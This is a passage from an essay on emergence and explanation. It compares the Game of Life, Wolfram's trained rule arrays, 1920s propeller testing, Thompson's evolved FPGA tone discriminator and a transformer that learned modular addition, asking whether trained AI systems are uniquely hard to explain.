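Unlike the glider, the R-pentomino grows irregularly, scattering debris and sending out gliders. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) asks whether it grows forever, and says that as far as anyone knows the only way to find out is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 generations. Apart from the gliders that have escaped, what remains just fits into an area of 51 by 109 cells.

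No general method can take any starting pattern in Life and work out whether it will ever settle down, because Life can emulate any computer. A stream of gliders can carry a signal, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0, and other patterns can act as the logic gates that process it. Conway proved that such parts are enough to build a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

Suppose somebody had a general method for finding out whether any Life pattern eventually settles down. People can turn any program into a Life pattern that settles down exactly when the program stops, so they could also use the method to find out whether any program stops. They could then write a program called Contrary, which reads a program's text and uses the method to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If it would, Contrary runs forever. Otherwise, Contrary stops. Contrary,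 given its own text, would therefore stop if and only if it didn't stop. This is a contradiction, so the general method is impossible.

Mathematicians call such questions undecidable, building on Turing's 1936 work on what is now known as the halting problem. This means that no general method can predict the unlimited future of every pattern. We can always find out what a particular pattern looks like after 5,000 generations by running it that long, and for many patterns there are faster ways. Hashlife, an algorithm Bill Gosper described in 1984, stores the results for blocks of cells it has already processed, and can skip ahead by millions of generations on very regular patterns.

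### Is the need to simulate only a fact about us?

Deriving something by simulation, in Bedau's sense, means starting with the initial pattern, applying the rule to every cell, and repeating until we reach the generation we want to know about. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of generations. For the glider, the work hardly grows because we can use the formula instead, which takes one addition per coordinate whether we look ahead four generations or four million.

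Bedau's second example is whether a pattern soon produces a glider that lasts at least twelve generations. The answer is obvious for some patterns, such as an empty grid, which never produces one, or a lone glider, which already is one. For most random patterns, we have to run them and watch. Of two that Bedau ran, one was producing a glider by generation 26, while the other still had none by generation 115. Researchers can run many random patterns and state how often gliders appear as a statistical law, but they learn this law by observation, much as naturalists do.

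On Bedau's definition, weakly emergent behaviour has to be simulated because no shorter derivation exists, not because we are slow or haven't found the right formula. Even an imaginary calculator of enormous speed would have to go through every generation. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) argues that explanations of this large-scale behaviour cannot be compressed and have to follow the web of small causes step by step. He attributes this to how the causes are connected, which doesn't depend on anyone's mind.

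This seems to be the right reading of the definition, but it is much harder to show that a given pattern meets it. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every pattern, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut for a single pattern such as the R pentomino. The evidence that the R pentomino has no shortcut is that nobody has found one, which is a fact about people rather than about the pattern.

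Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that the definition of weak emergence should require compressible large-scale states as well as unavoidable simulation. A state is compressible if a description much shorter than a full list of the cells can capture it. Hovda (2008), in *Quantifying Weak Emergence*, treats weak emergence as a matter of degree and measures how much simulation a derivation needs.

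### Why Life is not deeply emergent

Conway did not know everything his rule could do. He suspected that no finite pattern could grow forever, and offered $50 to anyone who settled the question. Later in 1970, Gosper and his colleagues at MIT won the prize with the glider gun, a pattern that emits a new glider every 30 generations and so grows forever.

The gun was a surprise, but it has an ordinary mechanical explanation. It contains two patterns called queen bees, which travel back and forth and leave debris at the ends of their runs. A block of four living cells at each outer end destroys the debris there. When the queen bees collide in the middle, they produce a glider. We can test this explanation by removing one block. The queen bee on that side then crashes into its own debris, and the gun breaks down.

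People who understand parts such as gliders and guns can design machines with them. For example, to build a gate that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, they aim a signal, in which a glider is 1 and a gap is 0, across the stream of gliders from a gun. Two gliders that meet at right angles with the correct timing destroy each other, so the gun's gliders get through only where the signal has a gap. In 2000 Paul Rendell completed a working Turing machine in Life from such parts.

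We can explain events in Life partly because we can trace each one to the cells that caused it, and partly because we can describe patterns of cells as gliders, blocks and guns, which keeps the explanations short enough to follow and use. Tracing alone would not be enough, since we can also trace every multiplication in a language model and learn very little from the result.

The R-pentomino is the hardest case. We can explain each collision along the way, but the only explanation anyone has for why it settles after 1,103 generations rather than 900 is the whole sequence of events. Still, settling at that moment isn't a capability in any useful sense, because it doesn't accomplish a task. It would be more troubling if a system did something useful and the whole sequence was again the only explanation. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram thinks trained neural networks are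 typically like this.

### Computational irreducibility and trained systems

Wolfram's argument depends on what he calls computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its result with less computation than the process itself requires. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) explains the opposite case with bacteria that divide once per generation. Starting from one bacterium, a program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions to count them after *n* generations, which is more than a million for *n* = 20. This program is reducible because one that doubles the total each generation needs only 20 steps, and one that calculates 2²⁰ by repeated squaring needs even fewer.

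In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024), Wolfram tried to find the simplest systems that can still learn. He first trained an ordinary neural network of about 100 parameters to compute a simple function with jumps. He then removed most of the connections, so that each unit had at most two inputs, and the network could still learn the function. Finally, he replaced the network with what he calls a rule array.

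A rule array is a grid of black and white cells in which each row depends on the row above. Unlike in Life, the rule can differ from one position to another. In one version, each position uses either AND, which makes a cell black if both cells that feed into it are black, or XOR, which makes it black if exactly one of them is. The choices of rule play the role of the weights in a neural network.

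To train the array, Wolfram changed the rule at one random position at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. One goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 30 steps. A successful run took 1,705 changes, of which 780 contributed to the final array. He also represented numbers by the position of a black cell and trained arrays to compute the function he had given the neural network. After 50,000 attempted changes, one array came close to the right answer for every input.

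The method worked on many other tasks, including logical functions of several inputs. Different sequences of random changes led to different solutions, and most of them looked like a mess in which Wolfram could see no mechanism. He concluded that training usually selects a computation that happens to give the right results from a vast supply of complicated ones, rather than building a mechanism. He compares this to building a wall from stones that are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available.

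Researchers could still trace every step of such a system, but Wolfram says they should not expect a "global human-level explanation" of what it does. He thinks that if engineers required every trained system to be understandable, they would rule out irreducible computations, and he doubts that machine learning could then be as successful as it is.

### A particular capability may still have a short explanation

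Wolfram's experiments show that a search can succeed without finding a tidy solution, even when one exists. When the pattern had to survive for 50 steps, he could easily construct a solution by hand with a single instance of one rule in the right place. Random changes normally didn't find that solution. The result also depends on the training method. When he started from a uniform array and always made the most helpful change, he got a solution to this kind of task that he describes as very "mechanical". The same method got stuck on the function with jumps.

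Wolfram's evidence that the messy arrays have no explanation is weaker, because it comes mostly from looking at pictures of them. An array can look random and still be easy to analyse. One of his examples computes a function of three inputs, *p* XOR (*q* OR *r*). In an array of ANDs and XORs, we can write a formula for each cell in terms of the inputs, simplify it, and use it to work out the next row. For an array with a dozen or so rules, this takes only school algebra. The method becomes unmanageable in large arrays, but Wolfram did not show that every other method would fail too. He says we can "expect" the trained processes to be irreducible, but he does not prove it.

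Even a proof that a system is irreducible would not show that it is unpredictable. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that Wolfram's definition of irreducibility is ambiguous, and that none of the usual ways to make it precise rules out prediction in general. If irreducibility is defined using the halting problem, no single method can predict every case, but there may still be many methods that each work for a large class of cases. If it is defined by how the amount of computation grows, it guarantees unpredictability only over very long times. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of work in each pass, so proving irreducibility in either sense would not show that a particular pass cannot be predicted with less computation.

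Approximation can also help predict supposedly irreducible automata. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), who merged neighbouring cells of such automata into larger cells and found that a simpler rule sometimes described the result. Physicists use the same kind of averaging to treat air as a fluid. But the simpler rule can leave out nearly everything that made the original automaton interesting. One that he mentions is perfectly predictable because it turns every cell white.

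The strongest reply to Wolfram is that people can explain a system without being able to predict it, as with the double pendulum. No general method can determine whether Rendell's Turing machine will ever stop on an arbitrary program, but Rendell can say what each part does and how the parts work together. So a trained network might use a method that people can understand, even if its calculation has no shortcut.

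The glider shows that an explanation can be very short even in a system that no one can predict in general. Wolfram similarly says that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, where simple laws hold, but he is unsure whether the pockets in a trained machine learning system will include anything people want to know about it. General arguments about computation can't settle this, so researchers have to examine particular networks. In at least one case, a small network trained on modular addition, they found a short explanation.

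## Aircraft propellers: design from test data without a full theory

Propeller designers a century ago could not accurately calculate a new propeller's performance from the physics of air, but they could predict it well from tests of similar propellers. Their situation was nearly the opposite of the Game of Life, where people know every rule and still can't always predict what will happen.

William Durand and Everett Lesley ran many of those tests at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926 for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the forerunner of NASA. In *What engineers know and how they know it*, the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti (1990) describes their method as parameter variation, in which engineers systematically change a device's features or operating conditions and measure its performance each time. Vincenti says they do this to get the numbers they need for a design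 when no theory can supply them.

### What the theory left out

Designers knew how a propeller works. Each blade is a twisted wing that pushes air backwards as it turns, and the air pushes the aircraft forwards. By 1900 engineers had two methods of calculation based on this idea.

Momentum theory treats the propeller as a disc that speeds up the air passing through it. Suppose air reaches the disc at the flight speed V and ends up moving backwards, relative to the aircraft, at a higher speed W. For each kilogram of air, the propeller does V(W − V) of useful work on the aircraft and puts ½(W² − V²) of energy into the air. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the highest possible efficiency:

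2V / (V + W).

If the air leaves 20 per cent faster than it arrived, the efficiency limit is 2/2.2, or about 91 per cent. The formula shows why it is more efficient to speed up a lot of air slightly than a little air a lot. But it doesn't help anyone choose a blade, because none of its terms describe the blade.

Blade theory divides each blade into strips and treats each strip as a small wing. In *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, Durand and Lesley give the example of a strip 13 inches from the centre of a 3-foot propeller, set at about 21.6 degrees to the plane in which the propeller turns. Because the propeller moves forward as it turns, the air comes at the strip at 12.4 degrees to that plane, so the strip meets the air at an angle of 9.2 degrees. An engineer can measure the lift and drag of a wing with the same profile at that angle, then add up the results for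 all the strips.

A strip of a propeller blade behaves somewhat differently from a wing on its own. The propeller draws air in before the blades reach it, which changes the angle at which the air meets them, and each blade moves through air that the other has disturbed. Durand and Lesley wrote that there was no generally accepted theory for calculating how much to correct for these effects. They therefore left the corrections out, hoping that the simple theory's errors would be regular enough to fix with a rule of thumb.

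Durand and Lesley compared the theory with tests of 80 model propellers. In 300 calculations for normal working conditions, the theory's figure for the power a propeller absorbs was wrong by 7.6 per cent on average. It was too low 153 times and too high 147 times. The theory usually gave too little power for narrow blades and too much for wide ones, but they found the errors too "capriciously distributed" for the theory to be useful beyond rough estimates and comparisons. An error of that size matters to a designer because a propeller that absorbs more power than expected keeps the engine from reaching its proper speed.

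### Forty-eight model propellers

The first round of tests, which Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, reported in 1918, covered 48 models, each 3 feet across and made by hand from sugar pine. They differed in five ways:

- The pitch was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times the diameter. Pitch is the distance the propeller would advance in one turn if it moved through the air like a screw through wood.
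- The pitch was either the same all along the blade or varied from hub to tip.
- The average width of the blade was 15 or 20 per cent of the propeller's radius.
- The outline of the blade was either nearly straight or curved and tapering.
- The face that pushes the air was either flat or hollow.

Durand and Lesley made a model for each of the 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. They could therefore see what each feature did by comparing models that differed only in that feature.

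They ran each model in a wind tunnel at a range of speeds, usually in a wind of about 30 or 40 miles per hour. They measured the wind speed, the density of the air, the revolutions, the thrust and the torque, the twisting force needed to turn the propeller.

Thrust and power both rose with pitch, as Durand had expected. Narrow blades were generally more efficient than wide ones, and flat faces more efficient than hollow ones, though blades with hollow faces absorbed 11 to 35 per cent more power. Some pairs of models broke these patterns, and Durand mostly listed the exceptions without explaining them. Later rounds added other shapes. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) puts the final total at 125 propellers and the contract at $4,000.

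### How a small model can stand for a large propeller

The results would have been of little use if they had applied only to 3-foot propellers in a gentle wind. Durand plotted them against a quantity that engineers now call the advance ratio,

J = V/(nD),

where V is the flight speed, n the number of revolutions per second and D the diameter. For an aircraft flying at 50 metres per second with a 2.5-metre propeller that turns 25 times a second,

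J = 50 / (25 × 2.5) = 0.8.

The aircraft therefore moves forward 0.8 propeller diameters, or 2 metres, with each turn. The units cancel, so J is a pure number. A 0.9-metre model turning 25 times a second in a wind of 18 metres per second also has a J of 0.8. If the two propellers have the same shape, their blades meet the air at the same angles, and the flow pattern should be nearly the same.

At J = 0.8 the designer reads three numbers off the measured curves for that shape: a thrust coefficient C_T, a power coefficient C_P and the efficiency η. In the form that engineers use today, with ρ for the density of the air,

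thrust = C_T ρn²D⁴, power = C_P ρn³D⁵, η = J × C_T / C_P.

Suppose both coefficients are 0.06. At sea level the full-size propeller then gives about 1,790 newtons of thrust, absorbs 112 kilowatts and has an efficiency of 80 per cent. If the engine can supply only 100 kilowatts at that speed, it will turn the propeller more slowly than planned, and the designer should look at the curves for a smaller pitch or try a smaller diameter. Durand also redrew his results as charts, so that a designer who knew the engine's power, its speed and the flight speed could read off the right diameter.

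Matching J does not make the two flows exactly the same. Durand listed fifteen things that might affect a propeller, including the viscosity of the air, its compressibility and the bending of the blades. Viscosity affects the model and the real propeller in the same way only if the wind speed multiplied by the diameter is the same for both. A 3-foot model of an 8-foot propeller flying at 72 miles per hour would therefore need a wind of 192 miles per hour, about three times the highest speed planned for the tunnel. Durand neglected viscosity and, for many purposes, compressibility and bending too, but acknowledged that only experience could justify this.

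The early evidence was encouraging, since four models of the same shape, from 30 to 48 inches across, gave nearly the same coefficients. In 1924 Lesley tested five full-size propellers in flight while Durand tested models of them at Stanford. To find thrust in flight, Lesley first measured the aircraft's drag at each speed by having it glide with the propeller giving almost no thrust. Durand and Lesley (1926) report in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* that the efficiencies were close to those of the models, but thrust and power were both 6 to 10 per cent higher in flight. The gap in power is uncertain because they inferred power from ground tests of the engine, which lost about 3.5 per cent of its power during the work.

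A designer could allow for a gap of this size. According to Painter, aircraft engineers used the Stanford data for many years to match propellers to engines and airframes.

### The steam engine and the "unprecedented" claim

Amodei's claim that the lack of understanding in AI is essentially unprecedented is wrong if it means that engineers have normally had a theory before they built something. Vincenti said in an interview, *What Engineers Know* (Invention & Technology), that practice usually comes before theory and that exceptions are hard to find.

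Vincenti's example was the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and James Watt's much better design was at work by the 1770s. But Sadi Carnot did not publish his analysis of how much work an engine can get from heat until 1824, and thermodynamics became a science only around 1850. Vincenti said that thermodynamics began with people trying to explain and calculate the performance of existing engines. Still, the builders knew what the parts of an engine were for. In Newcomen's engine, steam condensed under a piston and left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Newcomen's contemporaries could follow this, although they couldn't calculate the most work that a given amount of coal could do.

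AI developers also rely on measured curves where they have no adequate theory. For example, they use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to results from small models, to forecast how well larger models will predict text.

But Amodei was complaining about more than a missing theory. Developers can't say precisely why a model chose a particular word, whereas propeller designers could often say that one propeller gave more thrust than another at the same J because its blades were steeper and met the air at a larger angle. They could check this by making a steeper blade and testing it.

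They could give such answers partly because they had chosen the shape themselves. Durand and Lesley did not know in advance which of the 48 models would be most efficient, so their work was a kind of search. But people had drawn each model and could name and measure every feature that varied, whereas nobody chooses a neural network's parameters in this way.

Engineers who know what the parts are for can also investigate why a theory fails. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes a case from Vincenti's own research on supersonic wings in the 1940s. A new theory that left out friction predicted that a triangular wing would have less drag if its thickest part were nearer the front. He and his colleagues tested one wing that was thickest in the middle and another that was thickest nearer the front, and found the opposite. Turbulent air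 causes more friction, so they then coated the wings with a liquid that dries faster where the flow is turbulent. The flow was smooth over about three quarters of the first wing but only a quarter of the second, so moving the thickest part forward had increased the friction.

A propeller also has a narrow job, turning torque into thrust. J summarizes most of the conditions it meets in flight, so a few dozen measurements cover nearly everything a designer needs to know. Even outside the tested range, the incomplete theory gave designers some warning of trouble. For example, propellers lose efficiency when their tips approach the speed of sound, and Durand had listed compressibility among the neglected effects. A language model, by contrast, can receive any text, and no single number summarizes its possible inputs. Amodei writes that because developers don't understand a model's mechanisms,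 they cannot meaningfully predict certain harmful behaviours and so struggle to rule them out.

### Why an incomplete theory is not deep emergence

A propeller's thrust is not deeply emergent, because designers shaped the blades to produce it and could explain how they did so. In 1920, designers knew that the blades produced thrust by working like wings, though nobody could derive exactly how much thrust a given shape would produce. Their explanation was arguably incomplete, but it was right about the mechanism. Better theories of the flow around propellers later improved the numbers without overturning that explanation.

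Propellers and steam engines are therefore only partial precedents for Amodei's claim. They show that people can rely on a machine before anyone has a full theory of it, but not that people can build one without knowing how it works. Breeding is a closer precedent, because for thousands of years people produced new kinds of dogs and wheat by choosing which parents to cross, without knowing how an embryo or a seed develops. Like AI developers, they selected results without designing the mechanism. But breeders started from organisms they had not built, and they could not inspect the genes they were selecting.

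AI is unusual because its developers have full access to a system they made and still cannot explain most of what it does. If Amodei meant this combination, his claim is much easier to defend, though there is at least one small precedent. In the 1990s, a computer search produced an electronic circuit that its maker could take apart piece by piece but struggled to explain.

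## An evolved electronic circuit that resisted explanation

Adrian Thompson ran the search at the University of Sussex. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output steady at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. Thompson (1996) suggests in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* that such a circuit might decode data from a telephone line.

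Most chips have permanent wiring. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that users can rewire by writing new values into its memory. His chip, the Xilinx XC6216, had 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could apply a simple logical function, such as AND, to signals from its four neighbours, and could also pass signals straight through. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, with one input and one output. Each cell takes 18 bits to configure, so a string of 1,800 bits describes a whole circuit, and there are about 10^542 such strings.

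An engineer would normally include a clock, a component that ticks at a steady rate, and count the ticks in each cycle of the tone. Thompson left out the clock and any other timing component. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. He reports that many people thought 100 cells could not do the task without help.

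### One generation of the search

The computer began with 50 random strings. It then produced each new generation as follows:

1. It reset the chip and loaded one string, so that the circuit physically existed.
2. It played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order.
3. For each tone *t*, an instrument added up the output voltage over the half second to give a reading, i_t.
4. The computer calculated the circuit's score, or fitness, as (1/10) × |k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|.
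5. After scoring all 50 circuits, it copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It bred the other 49 from parents that it chose at random but with a bias towards high scores, so that the best string could expect twice as many offspring as the middle one. With a probability of 0.7, it joined part of one parent's string to part of another's.
6. It flipped a few bits at random in the offspring, 2.7 per string on average.

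The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal, so the score measures the gap between the average output voltages for the two tones. A circuit stuck at 5 volts scores zero, and one that outputs 0 volts for one tone and 5 for the other gets the highest score. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the gap, either tone can produce the higher voltage.

A circuit that merely copies its input should score zero on this test, because both tones are high half the time. But Thompson's instrument was slightly sensitive to frequency, so with equal constants such circuits scored just enough for the search to get stuck on them. He therefore adjusted the constants until copying scored zero. In earlier experiments he had checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and those searches failed.

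The best of the first 50 circuits gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best circuit roughly copied its input, and by generation 2,550 it produced waveforms that Thompson says would look "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and he stopped at 5,000. At five seconds each, the 250,000 tests come to about two weeks, during which Thompson worked on a different project.

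### Thirty-two cells

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first removed everything that had no path to the output, which left about half the cells and wires. He then returned to the full circuit and wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1 and tested the circuit again. If the score dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed and tried another. Some cells had so little influence that the program detected no change until it had fixed several of them. Thompson checked these himself by watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

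In the end 32 cells mattered, and a few of these had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant, in the top-left corner, caused only stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Doing the same to the logic function of another, at the bottom right, badly damaged the circuit's performance, even though that function's result went nowhere. Two working connections also ran through this cell. Thompson thought that the unconnected cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

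Popular accounts often exaggerate this. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) describes 37 working cells, five of them unconnected, and claims that disabling any of the five stopped the chip from distinguishing the tones. The figure of 37 probably comes from Davidson's *Creatures from primordial silicon* (1997), which counts 32 essential cells and "a further five". But Thompson's count of 32 already includes the unconnected cells.

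The circuit also depended on temperature, because its only time reference was the physical behaviour of its components. The chip's case had stayed within about 5 degrees of 31.2 °C during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong voltage a small fraction of the time.

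When Thompson loaded the circuit into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999), by Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell, reports that the original circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model. Taubes describes more severe effects in *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, writing that Thompson's circuits stopped working if the temperature changed by a few degrees or if someone moved them to another chip.

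It isn't surprising that the chip made a difference. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same modern model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a difference of nearly 6 per cent. Digital designers make such variations harmless with a clock that gives every part time to settle at 0 or 1.

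### What the later analysis explained

In 1997, Thompson told Davidson about the evolved circuit: "I don't have the faintest idea how it works." Two years later, he and Layzell could explain most of it.

They first assumed that every cell was an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit as a diagram with three parts, A, B and C. All three contain loops that feed signals back to where they came from. When the input goes high, gates in A and B break the loops in those parts. An AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever its other input does, so no signal can circulate through it. A and B settle within 20 nanoseconds and stay constant until the input goes low again. The loop in C holds the output steady by feeding it back to itself.

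The output changes only when the input drops from high to low, and its value then depends on how long the input has just been high. The input stays high for 500 microseconds with the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds with the 10 kHz tone. The output has the right value within 200 nanoseconds of the drop. But if nothing in the circuit changed while the input was high, it was hard to see how the circuit could have measured that time.

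Thompson and Layzell therefore checked whether the circuit was inactive. A chip of this type uses more power when its voltages change, but this chip's power use fell to the idle level while the input was high. They also routed signals from inside the loops to an external pin, one at a time, and saw no activity. Finally, they built a detector from two cells for pulses that might be too short to show up at the pin, and it detected none.

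They learned more by studying the circuit's ancestors. The first ancestor to respond to frequency oscillated after each high pulse, at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate. This new response appeared without any change to the circuit's logic diagram. The mutations between the two had altered only details such as where a cell took an input that its function did not use.

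In the final circuit, part A starts to oscillate when the input drops, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation differ with the pulse's length. Parts B and C turn that difference into a steady output. This depends on precise delays in the connections from A to B and C, and the unconnected cells all lie on or beside those connections. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays in a simulation, the effect resembled that of interfering with the unconnected cells. They concluded that these cells fine-tune the delays. This explanation is less exotic than "magnetic flux", which Damn Interesting offers as the likely one.

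The researchers could not explain how the pulse's length affects the way A starts to oscillate. Something on the chip must change slowly during the pulse while every logic value stays the same. Neither a simulation of the whole circuit nor a copy made from separate small chips reproduced the effect. The researchers ruled out circulating signals, self-heating and metastability, in which a component hovers between 0 and 1. Their best guess was that a tiny unintended capacitance somewhere on the chip was slowly charging or discharging.

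Even this incomplete explanation was useful. A circuit with feedback can work for a long time and then suddenly behave differently, and a five-second test would almost certainly miss the change. People can't test a circuit for as long as they hope to use it. But Thompson and Layzell knew that A and B return to the same fixed state every time the input goes high, so they could say that such a failure was very unlikely even beyond the time they had tested. By contrast, the chip researcher Pierre Marchal, whom Davidson quotes, had "no problem" with circuits that nobody understands and thought that thorough testing would make them safe.

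### Why such a small circuit was hard to explain

Thompson had trouble explaining his circuit even though it was tiny and predictable. Its 1,800 bits take up as much space as 225 characters of ordinary computer text, and most of its cells did nothing useful. At its normal temperature, it gave a steady 0 volts for any frequency up to about 1.6 kHz and a steady 5 volts for any above about 4.5 kHz.

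Thompson's own account of how engineers work suggests a better reason. Engineers divide a system into parts that they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and treat each group of parts as a single unit. Without these restrictions, Thompson says, someone designing the circuit on paper would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. An evolutionary search only has to test each circuit, so Thompson deliberately left the restrictions out. But the restrictions also make a finished circuit easy to explain, because they give each part a separate job and keep unintended physical effects from mattering.

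Thompson and Layzell considered this probably the strangest evolved circuit anyone had reported, so it may not be typical. But it was not the only one that was hard to explain. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Layzell and Jon Bird later evolved a set of oscillators, and that even those that worked legitimately were often impossible to analyse.

In another essay, *On Engineering and Emergence*, Fromm claims that we cannot master the engineering of a complex system without understanding it, although he also recommends evolutionary algorithms as one way to create such systems. If "master" means getting the system to work, Thompson's circuit is a counterexample. But Fromm has a point if it means knowing the conditions under which the system will keep working, because Thompson had to find those by experiment, using a light bulb and an open window to change the circuit's temperature.

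### Was it only unmeasured physics?

Better measurements would probably have shown how ordinary physics produced the part of the circuit's behaviour that Thompson and Layzell left unexplained. Thompson had every bit of the design, could change any cell and could go back to the circuit's ancestors. But he couldn't measure everything that happened inside the chip, and connecting a probe sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working. He did not have the full access that deep emergence requires, so the unexplained timing effect is better described as unmeasured than as deeply emergent.

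The objection is weaker for the part that the researchers did explain. They needed measurements for that too, but they also had to find a useful way to divide the circuit and work out what each piece did, which a complete record of every voltage would not have shown them. The circuit was therefore close to being deeply emergent between 1996 and 1999, and most of what made it so disappeared when they published their analysis.

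The missing effect later became harder to look for because Xilinx stopped making that series of chips. Whitley and colleagues revived the method on a modern chip, but they evolved an oscillator and a circuit with a strongly varying output, not one that distinguishes tones.

The objection has much less force against a trained neural network, because its builders already have the full access that Thompson lacked.

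## A small neural network that learned modular addition

Researchers with full access to a small trained neural network have worked out how it does modular addition, the arithmetic people use to add hours on a clock. Three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 11 + 3 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. With a modulus of 113 instead of 12, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17.

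Researchers chose modular addition, which doesn't require a neural network, because they know the right answer to every problem and can test a network on all of them.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. They trained each network on a random part of a table and tested it on the rest. The networks were transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, with about 400,000 parameters. Each number was represented as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 51 comes after 50.

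In the most dramatic run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of solving new ones until about step 100,000. It took close to a million steps to solve those almost perfectly. The team named this late improvement grokking.

Grokking typically occurred when a network had barely enough training data. With more data, the scores on old and new examples tended to rise together. The wait for success on new examples grew quickly as the data was reduced. On a task about rearranging five objects, when the training set was near the minimum size, removing 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 per cent. The networks failed on some operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, even when they trained on 95 per cent of the table.

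A network that answers every training example correctly can still reduce its loss by assigning higher probability to the correct answers. Many training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so favours solutions that work with small parameters. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data a network needed compared with most other methods they tried, although their million-step run did not use it.

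### How the network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Its dimensions imply roughly 227,000 parameters. They trained it with weight decay on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, going through them 40,000 times. The network soon got every training pair right, and after about 10,000 passes it could add nearly all the other pairs too.

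The researchers found that the network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by rotation. It uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency *k*. On the circle with frequency *k*, moving from one number to the next takes *k*/113 of a full turn, so the number *a* sits at the angle w_k*a*, where w_k = 2π*k*/113. The calculation has three steps:

1. The network looks up each input in a table called the embedding, which gives the coordinates of its point on the circle: cos(w_k*a*) and sin(w_k*a*) for *a*, and the same for *b*.
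2. It combines these into the coordinates of the point for *a* + *b*, using two identities from school trigonometry. If θ is the angle of *a* and φ the angle of *b*, then cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ, and sin(θ + φ) = cos θ sin φ + sin θ cos φ.
3. For every possible answer *c*, it calculates cos(w_k(*a* + *b* − *c*)), adds up the results for all its frequencies, and picks the *c* with the highest total.

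The second step requires multiplication, which is awkward for units that only add weighted inputs and replace negative totals with zero. Attention, the mechanism that lets the processing of one symbol draw on others, does part of the multiplication. It multiplies the information from each symbol by a weight that depends on the inputs, so it can compute the products in the identities. The network has no separate step for subtracting 113, because going past the top of the circle does that automatically.

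For 50 + 80, the term for the answer *c* at frequency *k* is cos(2π*k*(130 − *c*)/113). When *c* = 17, the angle is 2π*k*, or *k* full turns, so the term equals 1 at every frequency. Because 113 is prime, the term is less than 1 for every other answer at each of the frequencies.

One frequency would therefore be enough in principle, but some wrong answers come very close. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which score three possible answers as follows:

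| Frequency | *c* = 17 | *c* = 25 | *c* = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

With frequency 14 alone, the network would have to multiply its scores by thousands to be confident that the answer is 17 and not 25. That takes large parameters, which weight decay works against. Adding the other frequencies opens a wide gap, because they rarely favour the same wrong answers. (The real network weights its frequencies somewhat unequally.)

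### Testing the explanation

The first evidence came from the parameters. Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and waves of up to 56 frequencies, and a random list needs all 56. In the network's embedding, only six frequencies had appreciable size, and later parts of the network used five of those. In the middle of the network, a simple formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for over 85 per cent of the variation in 433 of the 512 units.

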